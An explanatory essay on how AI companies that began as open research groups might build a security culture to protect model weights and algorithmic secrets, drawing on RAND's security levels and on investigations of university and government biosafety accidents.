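# How AI organizations that began as research groups acquire a security culture, with lessons from academic biosafety

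## Open research norms and what high-assurance security asks

A security culture consists of the shared habits and priorities that determine how people in an organization handle deliberate harm, such as theft, spying or sabotage, when no one is checking. Weapons laboratories and intelligence agencies have had decades to build one, while the leading AI companies have had a few years. Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic all began as research groups, staffed by people who had made their careers by publishing, and they now hold assets that governments try to steal. University biologists who work with dangerous microbes had to make a similar change earlier, so their laboratories are the closest thing to a precedent.

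### The norms of open science

The sociologist Robert Merton described the ethos of academic science in 1942. In his account, results belong to the whole community, and a scientist keeps only the credit for a discovery. Credit goes to whoever publishes first, so researchers have a strong reason to share new results quickly. Publication also lets strangers look for mistakes. Another custom, which Merton did not list, is the autonomy of the lead researcher. A professor who wins a grant picks the problem, hires the students and runs the laboratory more or less as they see fit.

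The AI companies adopted much of this openness. Demis Hassabis, who co-founded DeepMind in London in 2010, described its aim as solving intelligence and then using it to solve everything else, and the company became known for its papers in *Nature*. OpenAI, founded in 2015, made the broadest promise. Its founders wrote that they would strongly encourage researchers to make their work public, including their code, and that the company would share any patents it obtained and work openly with other institutions. Anthropic, which former OpenAI employees started in 2021 as an AI safety and research company, was more guarded from the beginning. It published safety research but generally held back work that would make models more capable, saying it did not want to speed up the field.

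### How publication narrowed

Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's first research director, expected the company's openness to be temporary. In January 2016, about three weeks after the founding statement, he emailed Elon Musk, then co-chair, that it would make sense to be less open as the company came closer to building AI, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science" (released in OpenAI, 2024). Musk answered "Yup". By 2018 the plan was public, as OpenAI wrote in its charter that it still published most of its research but expected safety and security concerns to reduce this.

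The first real test of open research norms was GPT-2, a model trained to predict the next word in 40 gigabytes of internet text. OpenAI announced it in *Better language models and their implications* (2019) but withheld the full model for fear of malicious uses and released a much smaller version instead. According to MIT Technology Review, this February version was 8 percent of the size of the full model, OpenAI adopted the name "staged release" in May, and it released a version about a quarter of full size before the full model. When OpenAI published the code and weights of the largest version that November, it acknowledged that other groups had already released larger models. Altman (2026), in *Our principles*, called the original fear "a misplaced worry" but credited it with leading OpenAI to iterative deployment, the practice of releasing systems step by step and watching what happens.

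The GPT-4 technical report of March 2023 broke more sharply with open research norms. OpenAI gave benchmark scores but left out the model's size, architecture, hardware, training data and training method, citing competition and safety. Outsiders cannot easily separate the two motives, because a company protecting its lead would publish the same thin report as one trying to keep dangerous methods from spreading.

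In July 2026, Anthropic published *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026), which detailed improved attacks on HAWK, a digital signature scheme, and on a shortened version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither attack affected any system in use. On December 5, Anthropic (2026) and OpenAI jointly announced that each had found weaknesses in some of the cryptography that does protect the internet, but this time they withheld the methods. They had reported the findings to the US government and consulted it closely on what to disclose and when. They also restricted access to the findings, tightened security around their most capable models, and withheld the exact dates of discovery, which academic scientists usually want on record.

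A company can stop publishing without having a security culture. Withholding research from the public is easier than restricting what colleagues share with each other, and the same company may still let every employee read every document, discuss their work at conferences and take the code home on a laptop.

### What there is to steal

Security specialists discuss a model's weights, the numbers learned in training, more than any other asset. Anyone who copies the weights has the model. *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), from the nonprofit policy research organization RAND, explains why they matter so much. Training reportedly cost $78 million for GPT-4 and nearly $200 million for Google's Gemini Ultra, while running a stolen model would cost an estimated half a cent or less per thousand tokens (a token is a piece of a word). The thief would also be free of the developer's restrictions and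 monitoring. But weights fill terabytes, and most people who use a model never need to read the file itself, so a defender can keep it on a few machines and monitor the data leaving them.

Algorithmic secrets, which are unpublished methods that make training cheaper or models better, are worse in this respect. A follow-up report, *Securing AI Algorithmic Insights* (Brass-Gershovich, Steratore and colleagues, 2026), sorts them into methods used before and during training, methods applied to an already trained model, and methods for running a model faster or getting better output from it. It cites an estimate that, for language models from 2012 to 2023, the computing power needed to reach a fixed performance fell by half about every eight months. That is a yearly improvement of roughly 2.8 times (2 to the power 12/8) from better methods alone. Some of the most valuable methods are also very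 small. Participants in the RAND workshop behind the report said that an idea like the attention mechanism, the core of the transformer design that modern language models use, could leak through an overheard phone call or a chat at a party.

Stolen weights give the thief one finished model, while a stolen method can improve every model trained with it. The method is useful to the thief only if they have the chips, data and engineers to use it, or can sell it to someone who does.

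Internal systems come third. These are the accounts, code repositories, laptops, training clusters and monitoring tools that an intruder could use to reach the weights or methods, or to tamper with a model without taking anything. AI tools now belong on this list too. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues warned that a coding assistant with wide access to a company's code may show employees material they don't have permission to see.

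### Five levels of security

RAND's 2024 report set out five security levels, SL1 to SL5, each defined by the attacker it should stop. RAND interviewed 32 people, including government security specialists and senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed the minimum measures a company would need at each level. The 2026 report built a parallel scale for algorithmic secrets, using the same five attackers. Each level includes everything in the levels below it.

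| Level | Attacker | Rough size of the operation | Added for weights | Added for algorithmic secrets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs and untargeted attacks | One person, several days, up to $1,000 | Password rules, multifactor login, disk encryption | Little beyond the same basics |
| SL2 | Professional hackers making opportunistic attempts | One capable person, several weeks, up to $10,000 | All copies on a few monitored servers, none on laptops | Sensitive work goes only to teams that need it |
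| SL3 | Crime syndicates, industrial spies, insiders | Ten professionals, several months, up to $1 million, or one employee with good access | Staff use the weights only through software that hinders copying | Formal compartments with lists of authorized people; no personal devices for research |
| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state agencies | 100 specialists, a year, up to $10 million | Hardware limits on how fast data can leave; four independent layers of defense | Review of publications and social media; strict rules on foreign travel; no wireless internet in secure offices |
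| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | 1,000 specialists, several years, up to $1 billion | Storage on a fully isolated network, except for models in production; eight independent layers | No remote work; no one belongs to two top compartments; living quarters on site |

In the table, an insider threat is harm done, knowingly or not, by someone with authorized access. Compartmentalization means limiting each person's access to what their task requires. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues treated it as the central principle for protecting methods, because physical security cannot protect an idea.

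The last column of the table shows the conflict with open science. Researchers would hardly notice the measures up to SL2. From SL3 on, the measures restrict scientists' ordinary working lives, including what they may know about the work of the team next door, whether they may give a talk, and where they may travel. At SL5, even a brilliant researcher may not combine ideas from two protected projects. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues called this rule particularly hard on AI research, where people often need to integrate insights from several areas.

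The scale's definitions of attackers are clear and useful, but the claim that a given list of measures would stop a given attacker rests on expert judgment. Nobody has tested it by counting break-ins at companies on different levels. RAND found near-consensus among experts on SL1 and SL2, but not on the upper levels, where agreement matters most. Some of the people it interviewed thought the SL3 measures would suffice against everyone, while others thought no system could seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. They also disagreed about how many people should have access to the weights. Some insisted on the low tens, and others called such a cut unnecessary or unworkable. The experts RAND consulted for the 2026 report, many of them at a workshop in May 2025, mostly agreed that there was a security need and that strict measures would reduce productivity. They disagreed about whether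 a particular company's secrets justified that loss.

RAND judged in 2024 that no one could yet achieve SL5. Sella Nevo, who led that report, wrote in *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* (2025) that no existing facility could make full use of a leading model and also defend it against the attacks SL5 is meant to stop. Nevo doubted that companies would reach that level without help. A company bears only a fraction of the damage from a theft, and one that slows down for security will fall behind rivals that do not. The *SL5 Standard for AI Security* is a first attempt to turn the level into requirements for data centers. The companies publish frontier safety frameworks, which tie security and other safeguards to what a model can do. Outsiders can use the security levels to assess how much security those frameworks require.

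### Accident and attack

Biologists have separate words for two problems that AI companies tend to treat as one. Biosafety means preventing accidental infection or the accidental release of organisms from a laboratory. Biosecurity means preventing the theft, loss or deliberate misuse of dangerous organisms. Concern about biosecurity led the United States to list certain pathogens and toxins as select agents, whose possession requires registration and personnel screening. The same distinction separates safety culture, which covers habits for dealing with accidental harm, from security culture, which covers habits for dealing with an adversary who looks for the weakest habit.

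Good average behavior helps a great deal against accidents but much less against an attacker who needs only one failure. Suppose each of a company's 500 employees has a 1 percent chance of falling for a forged email, independently of the others. An attacker who writes to all of them will fool at least one with a probability of 1 − 0.99^500, which is over 99 percent. If training halves the error rate, that probability only falls to about 92 percent, whereas halving the rate of laboratory errors would halve the expected number of accidents. This is why the higher security levels rely so heavily on independent layers and on limiting what any single person can give away.

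### Reason's five components

The most widely used account of safety culture comes from the psychologist James Reason, who named five components in a 1997 book on organizational accidents. A hypothetical case shows how they fit together. A doctoral student opens a centrifuge and finds that a tube of live bacteria has leaked inside the sealed rotor. Nobody falls ill, so this is a near miss, an event that could have caused harm but did not.

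In a *reporting* culture, the student tells someone about the leak even though it has been wiped up and nobody would otherwise have known. The student will report it only in a *just* culture, where people trust that honest errors won't be punished and know that reckless conduct will be. Many organizations write down the first half of this as a rule of non-punitive reporting. In a *flexible* culture, authority moves to whoever knows most about the problem, so the technician who looks after the centrifuge can stop the professor's experiment that afternoon. In a *learning* culture, the laboratory works out that the tubes crack at high speed, buys different ones, and checks some months later that the leaks have stopped. In an *informed* culture, which Reason thought the other four added up to, the university's biosafety staff know that this was the fourth such leak in three laboratories.

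Most of this carries over to security, but the just culture is harder to transfer. When a vial is missing from a freezer, a safety investigator needs to know whether someone dropped it and who might have breathed it in, and the way to find out is to promise that nobody will get into trouble. A security investigator has to consider theft, so cannot honestly make that promise to everyone, and staff who have watched one such inquiry may hesitate to report the next miscount. Safety officers also want news of a near miss to travel widely so that other laboratories can learn from it, while a security officer may not want to publicize the vulnerability.

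### Normalization of deviance

Normalization of deviance is the process by which a repeated breach of a rule comes to seem acceptable because nothing bad has followed. The sociologist Diane Vaughan coined the phrase in her 1996 study of the space shuttle *Challenger*, which broke apart after launch in 1986 when a rubber seal failed in cold weather. Engineers had seen damage to such seals on earlier flights. Each safe return made the damage look more acceptable, until a condition that the design did not allow for had become a tolerated risk. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026), which applies the lessons of industrial disasters to AI, stresses that people in several teams at NASA and its contractors knew of the danger. The organization was unable to put that knowledge together and act on it.

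A laboratory version might start with a rule that staff must test every batch of killed bacteria for survivors before it leaves the high-containment room. The test takes two days. Someone with a deadline skips it once, and the batch turns out to be dead. After a year of dead batches, only new students run the test, and nobody remembers deciding to drop it. The drift is hard to resist because the dead batches are real evidence for the shortcut, but that evidence is weak. If one batch in 500 contains survivors, a laboratory that ships 50 untested batches has about a 90 percent chance that none of them contains any.

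Laboratories get even less feedback on security than on safety, because accidents tend to be noticed, whereas a successful theft leaves no sign that anything went wrong.

### The trouble with the word "culture"

Many engineers and security specialists distrust talk of culture, and they have a point. After a disaster, investigators conclude that the culture was bad, and their evidence is the disaster itself. If the same people with the same habits had been lucky, nobody would have written the report. The usual definitions don't help much, because almost anything fits them. Stanford University's biosafety manual defines safety culture as "the way we do things around here" and, citing the American Chemical Society, as a reflection of the "actions, attitudes, and behaviors" that people show toward safety.

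Signed policies and completed training courses do not guarantee a security culture. Kroll and colleagues listed symbolic compliance among the hazards they found in earlier disasters, in which people go through the motions of risk management as an end in itself without reducing the risk.

Behavior is better evidence, and four kinds of it can be inspected. An inspector can assess *reporting*, ideally by comparing the incidents that staff report with those that an independent check finds, because a rising count could mean more honesty or more accidents. Unannounced tests, such as a forged email or a stranger without a badge who walks in behind an employee, show *rule-following*. *Access* can be measured by counting how many people can open the freezer or read the model weights, and how many of them need to. *Speed of correction* can be judged by the time between a report and a working fix, and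 by whether managers will order a stand-down, which halts all work at a site until they have dealt with the problem. An organization can do well on one of these and badly on another, so describing its "culture" as a single thing would hide the differences.

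## Investigations of laboratory accidents

Official inquiries provide the most detailed evidence of how researchers behave around dangerous material, because investigators can question everyone involved, read the notebooks and check people's memories against door-card records. They look for both an immediate cause, which is what went wrong at the bench, and an organizational cause, which is what allowed it to go wrong. The usual model of how the two connect comes from James Reason, who also named the five components of safety culture. He compared an organization's defenses to slices of Swiss cheese, in which an accident happens when the holes line up.

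The table compares seven incidents at university and government laboratories. Laboratories that handle germs work at one of four biosafety levels (BSL). BSL-3 is for germs that can cause serious disease when inhaled, and BSL-4 is for those, like Ebola, that often kill and have few treatments. The US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) runs its own laboratories and helps regulate other laboratories.

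| Incident | Investigator | People harmed or exposed | Immediate cause | Organizational cause | Main consequence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SARS infection, Singapore, 2003 | Panel of 11 local and foreign experts | One student ill, no further spread | SARS virus in a West Nile virus sample | Thin training and records; nobody clearly responsible for a visiting student | Institute stopped BSL-3 work until it had fixed the faults |
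| *Brucella* infection, Texas A&M, 2006 | CDC | One worker ill; three others exposed to Q fever | Worker cleaned a chamber used for airborne germs | Unapproved experiments and staff; infections not reported | Suspension of select agent work; $1 million payment |
| Fire, UCLA, 2008 | California's workplace safety agency | One death | A chemical that burns in air ignited | Poor training, no protective coat | Fine and criminal charges |
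| Explosion, Texas Tech, 2010 | US Chemical Safety Board | One student badly injured | About 100 times the intended amount of explosive | Unwritten limit; safety office without power over professors | Safety office moved under the vice president for research |
| Anthrax, CDC, 2014 | CDC itself and the Department of Agriculture | Up to 75 possibly exposed, none ill | Chemical treatment that left some spores alive | No approved written plan | Laboratory closed; CDC-wide halt on moving samples |
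| H5N1 bird flu, CDC, 2014 | CDC itself and the Department of Agriculture | No known exposures | Hurried work mixed two flu viruses | No approved procedure; unclear reporting rules | Laboratory closed; tests for contamination before transfer |
| Fort Detrick, 2025 | FBI | One contractor possibly exposed to Ebola | Alleged deliberate damage to protective equipment | Not publicly established | Research halted, apparently for months |

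### Professors and the safety office

On January 7, 2010, a fifth-year graduate student at Texas Tech University was stirring an explosive compound in a mortar when it detonated. He lost three fingers, burned his hands and face, and injured an eye. The US Chemical Safety Board (CSB), a federal agency that investigates chemical accidents but cannot punish anyone, reconstructed the events in *Texas Tech University Laboratory Explosion* (2011).

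The student and a first-year colleague needed enough of the compound for several tests, so they decided to make about 10 grams in a single batch. The two professors in charge had set a limit of 100 milligrams, but they had told only some of the students in person and relied on senior students to tell the rest. None of the students CSB interviewed knew of a strict limit. They thought they should make "very small amounts", which they took to mean 200 to 300 milligrams. No laboratory, department or university rule required students to ask before making more. The students had noticed that small wet samples did not explode when struck, and assumed that a large wet one would be just as safe. The student took off his goggles after breaking up the clumps, then came back without them to stir the powder once more.

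Texas Tech's safety inspectors visited the chemistry department's 118 laboratories, frequently found violations, and reported them to the professor and the department chair, but often nobody fixed them. The U.S. Chemical Safety Board (CSB) traced this to the university's organizational structure. The safety office could not close a laboratory and saw itself as a consultant. It sat within the facilities office and reported to the vice president for administration and finance. Professors answered to the chair, the dean and the provost, while the vice president for research controlled internal research money. The safety office was not expected to send its findings to the provost or the vice president for research, so the senior officials with power over professors did not hear about the violations. The chair did, but chairs usually run laboratories of their own and have to keep working with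 their colleagues.

Some of the professors felt that inspectors who wrote to the chair were "building a case" against them, and said they could not "babysit" their students. CSB borrowed the word "fiefdoms" for this arrangement. The word describes how a safety office sees the autonomy that lead researchers customarily have in academic science.

After the explosion, Texas Tech put the safety office under the vice president for research. The professors lowered their limit to 50 milligrams and the university recorded it, although the review board for their research program would have allowed 500. The Department of Homeland Security, which funded the work, had set no safety terms specific to explosives, but after the accident it made a safety plan a condition of funding at all its university centers. Texas Tech and its partner universities also voluntarily stopped similar work, Texas Tech for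 about four months and others for up to ten. Within about a year, the funder had obtained changes that the university's own inspectors had no power to require.

An AI company has no provost, but it reproduces Texas Tech's arrangement if its head of security can only write to the person running a project and that person's manager cares mainly about the project.

The explosion came just over a year after a fire killed a staff research associate at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA). She had been working with tert-butyllithium, a liquid that ignites on contact with air. California's workplace safety agency fined the university after finding that she lacked proper training and protective clothing. Prosecutors also took the rare step of bringing felony charges against the professor who ran the laboratory, and settled the case in 2014 without a conviction.

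CSB saw the same gap behind both accidents. Many universities had modeled their chemical safety plans on a federal laboratory standard that mainly covered poisons and carcinogens, with little on fire and explosion. Texas Tech's plan, for example, required written procedures for work with carcinogens but not for work with explosives, such as the compound that injured the student. CSB asked the American Chemical Society to write guidance on assessing hazards in research laboratories, because the existing methods came from factories, where the work changes much less from week to week.

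### New work under old procedures

In August 2003, a 27-year-old doctoral student in Singapore caught SARS, more than two months after the last known case in the world. He had been studying West Nile virus as a visitor at the Environmental Health Institute, a government laboratory for mosquito-borne diseases. According to Singapore's Ministry of the Environment and National Environment Agency (2003), the institute had agreed during the SARS outbreak to grow live SARS virus for groups developing diagnostic tests.

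The health ministry appointed a panel led by Antony Della-Porta, a biosafety expert from the World Health Organization (WHO). *Biosafety and SARS Incident in Singapore* (Della-Porta et al., 2003) first considered whether the student might have carried the virus for months or caught it from someone he knew, but blood tests and interviews supported neither idea. He had worked in the BSL-3 laboratory three and a half days before he fell ill, which fits the incubation period. The frozen sample he had handled contained both viruses, and the virus from his body closely matched the only SARS strain the institute grew.

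The institute had opened its BSL-3 laboratory only nine months before starting work on SARS. Its manual had three pages on the laboratory, one of them a floor plan. The room had no gauge to show whether air pressure was keeping germs inside, and the freezer for virus stocks stood outside it, in a lower-containment area. Staff kept such poor records that the panel could not establish whether anyone was working with live SARS virus on the day of the student's visit, only that someone had been two days earlier.

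Nobody had made sure that the student could work safely at the host institute. His supervisor at the National University of Singapore had relied on the institute to do so. The panel attributed this partly to trust, because so many of Singapore's microbiologists had trained or worked at the university, and called it a failure by the supervisor. Health officials acted quickly and were also lucky. *Epidemiological indicators of accidental laboratory-origin outbreaks* reports 84 contacts of the student, 25 of whom went into home quarantine, and no further infections. The panel urged Singapore to write biosafety standards into law and to have outsiders inspect high-containment laboratories every year.

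A far more experienced laboratory made a comparable mistake in June 2014. CDC's bioterrorism laboratory gave technical support to about 150 other laboratories in the United States and abroad. Its staff wanted to know whether a machine that recognizes bacteria by their proteins could identify anthrax faster than the usual tests. They adopted a chemical treatment that another CDC laboratory had used to kill *Brucella*. But anthrax bacteria, unlike *Brucella*, form spores, which are much harder to kill.

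According to the CDC's report on the potential anthrax exposure (CDC, 2014), a scientist then treated eight kinds of dangerous bacteria, spread a little of each on growth plates to check for survivors, and saw nothing after 24 hours. The laboratory that supplied the method waited 48 hours. The scientist then moved the rest of the samples to lower-containment rooms, where people would take fewer precautions. At least two published papers recommended filtering anthrax samples to remove spores, but neither the scientist nor the supervisor knew of them. A harmless strain would also have worked, because the machine could not tell strains apart.

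HealthDay's *CDC Issues Tough Report on Anthrax Scare* (2014) put the number of potentially exposed workers at up to 75. CDC later narrowed the group, and CIDRAP, an infectious disease news service at the University of Minnesota, reported that 29 people were still classed as possibly exposed through the air. Nobody became ill. In follow-up experiments, 24 hours of the same treatment killed all but a handful of 50,000 spores, so CDC considered infection extremely unlikely. CDC named the lack of a written plan approved by senior staff as the overriding factor in the accident.

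In January 2014, a scientist in CDC's influenza division grew two bird flu viruses in one morning, a mild one called H9N2 and the far more dangerous H5N1. In its *Report on the Inadvertent Cross-Contamination and Shipment of a Laboratory Specimen* (2014), CDC calculated that the work would take at least 90 minutes with proper cleaning in between. Door and freezer records showed that the scientist left the suite 51 minutes after last opening the freezer, including the time for a compulsory shower. The scientist admitted rushing to get to a noon meeting. The whole division was under pressure to produce data for a WHO vaccine meeting in February. The division's virology branch had over 500 documents in its quality system, yet this laboratory had no approved procedure for handling several flu viruses on the same day.

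In three of these cases, from Singapore to CDC, people were doing something slightly different from what their procedures covered. More procedures would not obviously have helped a branch that already had 500 documents. The laboratories did not require anyone to check whether the work had changed and whether the old precautions still fitted. AI companies probably need such a check more often than biologists do, because a coding tool that was harmless last year may now be able to reach the model weights.

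### How the news got out

The Sunshine Project, a small nonprofit in Austin, used public records requests to uncover two incidents that Texas A&M University had not reported. In February 2006, a worker there caught *Brucella*, which can cause a long feverish illness, while cleaning a chamber for experiments with airborne germs. *Brucella* was on the select agent list, so the law required the university to tell CDC immediately, but it did not. Two months later, three more researchers tested positive for exposure to the bacterium that causes Q fever, also a select agent, and the university did not report that either (Dallas Morning News, 2007). According to AVMA's *CDC shuts down some research at Texas A&M* (2007), the university reported the *Brucella* case only in April 2007, after the group's inquiry.

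University officials said they thought they had to report only confirmed illnesses, not every exposure. That could explain their failure to report the Q fever exposures, but not their failure to report the *Brucella* case, because the worker exposed to *Brucella* had fallen ill.

CDC halted all of Texas A&M's work with select agents on June 30, 2007, and sent 18 investigators a month later. They came because of infections, but much of what they found concerned security. CIDRAP's *CDC details problems at Texas A&M biodefense lab* (2007) lists at least seven instances in which unapproved people had access to select agents, along with three missing vials, badly kept entry logs, and a staff list that did not match the government's. Some experiments with *Brucella* had no federal approval. An organization needs to know who is in its laboratories, both to protect those people from infection and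 to keep its vials secure.

The university paid $1 million in 2008, the largest penalty for select agent violations up to then. Most earlier fines had ranged from about $12,000 to $50,000, according to The Scientist's *$1 million fine for biosafety snafus*. The rules allowed up to $500,000 per violation, and a government spokesman counted over a dozen, CIDRAP reported, so the maximum would have been more than $6 million. When *The Scientist* asked whether the university acknowledged the breaches, its president, Elsa Murano, replied "Essentially, yes". That acknowledgement is missing from the official record of such settlements, the *Select Agents and Toxins* page of the US Department of Health and Human Services' inspector general (HHS OIG), which records that the settling parties deny any liability.

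In 2014, CDC's senior leaders learned of a contaminated sample from the agency's influenza division 47 days after a team leader there did. The H9N2 sample had gone to a Department of Agriculture poultry laboratory in March, where it killed chickens that should have survived a mild flu. On May 23 the laboratory told the CDC team leader that the sample contained H5N1, and the team confirmed it the same day. The team leader told nobody higher up, reasoning that the virus had never left high containment, and, by the leader's own account, thought first about having wasted a colleague's resources. Another CDC team kept working with the contaminated material for a month. Senior leaders learned of the mix-up on July 9. *CDC director kept in the dark* quotes Tom Frieden, the director at the time, as calling it the most distressing of that year's incidents, partly because the news had taken so long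 to reach him.

CDC concluded that the delay was not deliberate. The staff had taken the required training on select agents, but none of its practice scenarios resembled a contaminated shipment, and the division's reporting charts covered only exposures, injuries and illnesses. Someone who asked "Was anyone in danger?" got the answer no and did not pursue the matter. An AI researcher who finds a colleague's access key in a shared document may well reason the same way if nobody seems to have used it.

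The anthrax mistake was discovered by chance. The scientist had meant to sterilize the growth plates after 24 hours and throw them away, but could not open the sterilizer door and so put them back in the incubator. A week later a second scientist took them out and saw anthrax growing. CDC wrote that nobody would have discovered the event if the door had opened.

### Warnings that came earlier

Both Texas Tech and CDC had received a warning years before. About three years before the explosion at Texas Tech, a student in the same research groups confused units and made 30 grams of an explosive. When the student mentioned the quantity at a group meeting, the professor immediately divided the material into safer portions. The student who lost his fingers in 2010 was already working in the laboratory and saw this happen. In another near miss at about the same time, a reaction began to bang loudly,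 and the student running it fled. The groups concluded that students should stay nearby to inform the emergency services. They did not ask why a student had been running that reaction without a hazard assessment or a professor's advice. The 30-gram batch was never reported outside the groups, and some later members had not heard of either incident until after the explosion.

CDC's bioterrorism laboratory responded more formally to its warning. In 2006, it sent vials of anthrax DNA to two other laboratories, and one of them found live bacteria in the material. The laboratory introduced new quality checks and required its principal investigator to sign off on every transfer of DNA from dangerous bacteria. In 2014, staff did not apply the rule because they were moving protein extracts. The rule covered only DNA, but the lesson of the 2006 accident was to prove that any sample was dead before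 moving it.

This is the inquiries' best evidence on whether corrective measures last, because it covers eight years in the same laboratory, and it is discouraging. An AI company that reacts to a leaked document by locking down that type of document may be making the same mistake.

Fear of punishment could also have kept people quiet, although none of the inquiries demonstrated it. Congress's audit agency, GAO, studied Texas A&M together with accidents at two other sites, and the first lesson it listed was the need to find and remove barriers to reporting. In its anthrax report, CDC promised "appropriate personnel action" against people who had contributed to the incident or had been in a position to prevent it. That may have been fair, but it covers many people and could discourage the next scientist who finds growth on a plate from reporting it.

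### Fort Detrick and deliberate damage

Someone may have meant harm in the incident at Fort Detrick, Maryland, which does not appear to be true of the other six. The Integrated Research Facility there belongs to the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and is one of the few places in the world where scientists can take medical scans of animals infected with BSL-4 germs. Research there stopped on April 29, 2025, in what the Department of Health and Human Services called a safety stand-down, the same measure that the Los Alamos nuclear weapons laboratory had used two decades earlier.

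NIH gave little public explanation for the shutdown. A spokesman told *Wired* that there had been "personnel issues involving contract staff that compromised the facility's safety culture", as quoted in Gizmodo's *RFK Jr.-Led HHS Has Shut Down Federal Lab*. NIH placed the facility's director on leave, and staff learned by internal email that Homeland Security officials would padlock the BSL-4 freezers. Later press reports alleged that a dispute between researchers had led to intentional damage to protective equipment, which may be a BSL-4 worker's only barrier against the virus. The health secretary, Robert F. Kennedy Jr., told senators in May that the FBI was investigating and that a contractor might have been exposed to Ebola, according to Congresswoman Elfreth's office (2025).

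In June 2025, Maryland's members of Congress requested a timeline and the reasons for the pause. On March 18, 2026, three of them wrote again with 11 questions and a deadline of April 1. In the letter, which Senator Van Hollen's office (2026) published, they asked what the FBI had found, when the stand-down had ended, whether any safety procedures had changed, and what had become of the 168 people who worked there. A year after the incident, the area's legislators still had no public account of what had happened or what anyone had done to prevent a repeat.

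They also suspected that more than safety was involved. NIH had moved the facility to a different division, and its parent institute was reportedly giving less priority to research on biological threats. *Gizmodo* had recommended skepticism from the start, noting that Kennedy had promised before taking office to try to shut down infectious disease research at NIH. Even if the sabotage was real, the closure could also have suited people who wanted less of this research, and without the findings outsiders cannot tell how much each contributed to the decision.

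The Fort Detrick incident is the most relevant to security culture because it may involve an insider who chose to do harm. It also offers the least to learn from, probably because investigators of a possible crime have good reasons to keep the evidence confidential, and the employer has its own reasons to do so.

### How far to trust the inquiries

The inquiries are strongest on what physically happened. Investigators compared the SARS virus from a patient with the strain in a freezer, and checked a scientist's description of a careful procedure against a 51-minute door record. Such evidence can show that a particular route to disaster exists. A single well-documented case can also refute a reassuring belief, such as the belief that regular inspections are enough to keep laboratories safe.

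The inquiries reveal much less about how common a problem is, partly because they cover only failures that somebody noticed. The anthrax mistake came to light because a door stuck, and the flu mix-up because chickens died. GAO described a worse case, in which a US military laboratory accidentally sent live anthrax to nearly 200 other laboratories over 12 years before the Department of Defense found out in 2015. In year 11, that laboratory's record would still have looked clean. Many laboratories also do not report their accidents, so nobody can tell how many resemble the known ones.

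Hindsight is another problem, because people who know how a story ended tend to see the ending as more predictable than it was, as the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff showed in experiments in the 1970s. An investigator who knows that anthrax survived will notice every shortcut that preceded it, including the ones that made no difference. CDC listed the 24-hour wait among the actions that contributed to the incident, but conceded elsewhere in the same report that waiting 48 hours might not have revealed anything, because the chemicals could have slowed the bacteria's growth. Most chemistry graduate students at Texas Tech had never taken the general safety course, but CSB thought the course would probably not have prevented the explosion, and treated the gap only as a sign of poor management.

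Some investigators also had a stake in the findings, as when CDC reviewed its own two incidents. Its reports were harsh, and CDC (2014) acknowledged that the Department of Agriculture's separate investigation of the flu incident reached many of the same findings, which is some reassurance. Still, an agency that investigates itself may find it easier to blame a missing procedure than its own budget or leadership. The flu report did criticize the understaffing of CDC's internal select agent office, which had four people for its main campus.

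The most serious weakness of such investigations is that they lack a comparison group. Texas Tech's safety office had no more power over the other 117 chemistry laboratories than over the one where the explosion happened. The office's lack of power may have made an accident more likely, but it cannot explain why this laboratory had one and the others did not.

Accident reports alone can't show whether laboratories whose safety office lacks the power to close them have more accidents, because that also depends on how common such offices are among all laboratories. Suppose investigators looked at many laboratories with serious accidents and found that 90 percent had such an office. If 90 percent of all laboratories have one, those laboratories have the same accident rate as the rest. If only 30 percent do, their accident rate is 21 times that of the rest (0.9/0.3 divided by 0.1/0.7).

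Della-Porta and colleagues came closest to a comparison, since they also visited three other institutions in Singapore. The hospital and defense laboratories were in much better condition than the one where the student caught SARS, but the university's microbiology department was not. Staff or students there were using open flames inside safety cabinets, which can blow germs back at the user, and the panel doubted that anyone used the well-presented safety manual. Yet the panel linked no infection to that department, which did not work with live SARS virus. Four sites are too few to separate the effect of bad habits from the effect of the germs each laboratory kept, and the panel knew from the start which laboratory had failed.

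The evidence for the recurring causes therefore varies in strength. Procedures were missing or unsuitable in at least four of the seven incidents, and reporting was late or absent in two, not counting the near misses that Texas Tech kept within its research groups. A safety office's lack of authority over professors, often the first thing a reformer would want to fix, is documented in detail only at Texas Tech. CSB had gathered preliminary information on 120 university laboratory incidents since 2001, but it had no count of near misses and no national reporting system that could provide one.

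## Surveys and field studies of laboratory safety culture

Accident investigators visit laboratories where something has gone wrong. Surveys also cover laboratories where nothing has gone wrong, or where nobody noticed that it had, so they can provide some of the comparison that accident investigations lack. But surveys rely on researchers to describe themselves, and researchers choose whether to respond.

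### The 2012 international survey

UCLA opened a Center for Laboratory Safety in 2011, a little over two years after the fatal fire there. The next year the center commissioned the first international survey of how researchers see and practice safety. Nature Publishing Group and BioRAFT, which sells software for safety compliance, helped launch it. About 2,400 scientists answered, mostly in the United States and Britain.

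According to Scientific American's *Safety Survey Reveals Lab Risks*, 86 percent of respondents believed that their laboratory was safe, yet just under half had been injured there. These figures are compatible because most of the injuries were cuts and needle pricks, and a chemist who has cut a finger once in 20 years can reasonably call the laboratory safe. But 30 percent had witnessed at least one injury that needed medical attention, and more than a quarter of the junior researchers had hurt themselves without telling their supervisor.

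Answers became less reassuring as the questions became more specific. EHS Today, a trade magazine for safety managers, reported that 95 percent of respondents called laboratory safety personally important, but 54 percent did not wear a lab coat at all times and 40 percent had received no training on the particular hazards they worked with. A survey of an AI company should show the same pattern. Nearly all employees will agree that security matters, so it is more useful to ask how often they pasted internal code into an outside tool last month.

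Respondents named "time and hassle" and apathy as the biggest obstacles to safer work. One wrote, "If I could have selected apathy three times over, I would have." Two-thirds thought inspections improved safety, but two-fifths thought safety training was more about complying with regulations than about improving safety.

The law seems to affect how researchers assess risks, or at least which forms they use. Almost two-thirds of the British scientists assessed risks on their organization's approved form, which British rules require, compared with a quarter of the Americans. More than half of the Americans said they assessed risks "informally". The survey could not show whether the British assessments were better.

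In 2016, Imke Schroeder of the UCLA center and several colleagues published a comparison of academic, government and industry researchers based on the same data. Academics reported wearing protective equipment less consistently than industry researchers did. This is mildly encouraging for AI companies, which hire academics but can set rules as industrial employers do. It doesn't prove that a company can change a scientist's habits, though, because careful people may prefer to work in industry, and industrial scientists may be more reluctant to admit a lapse.

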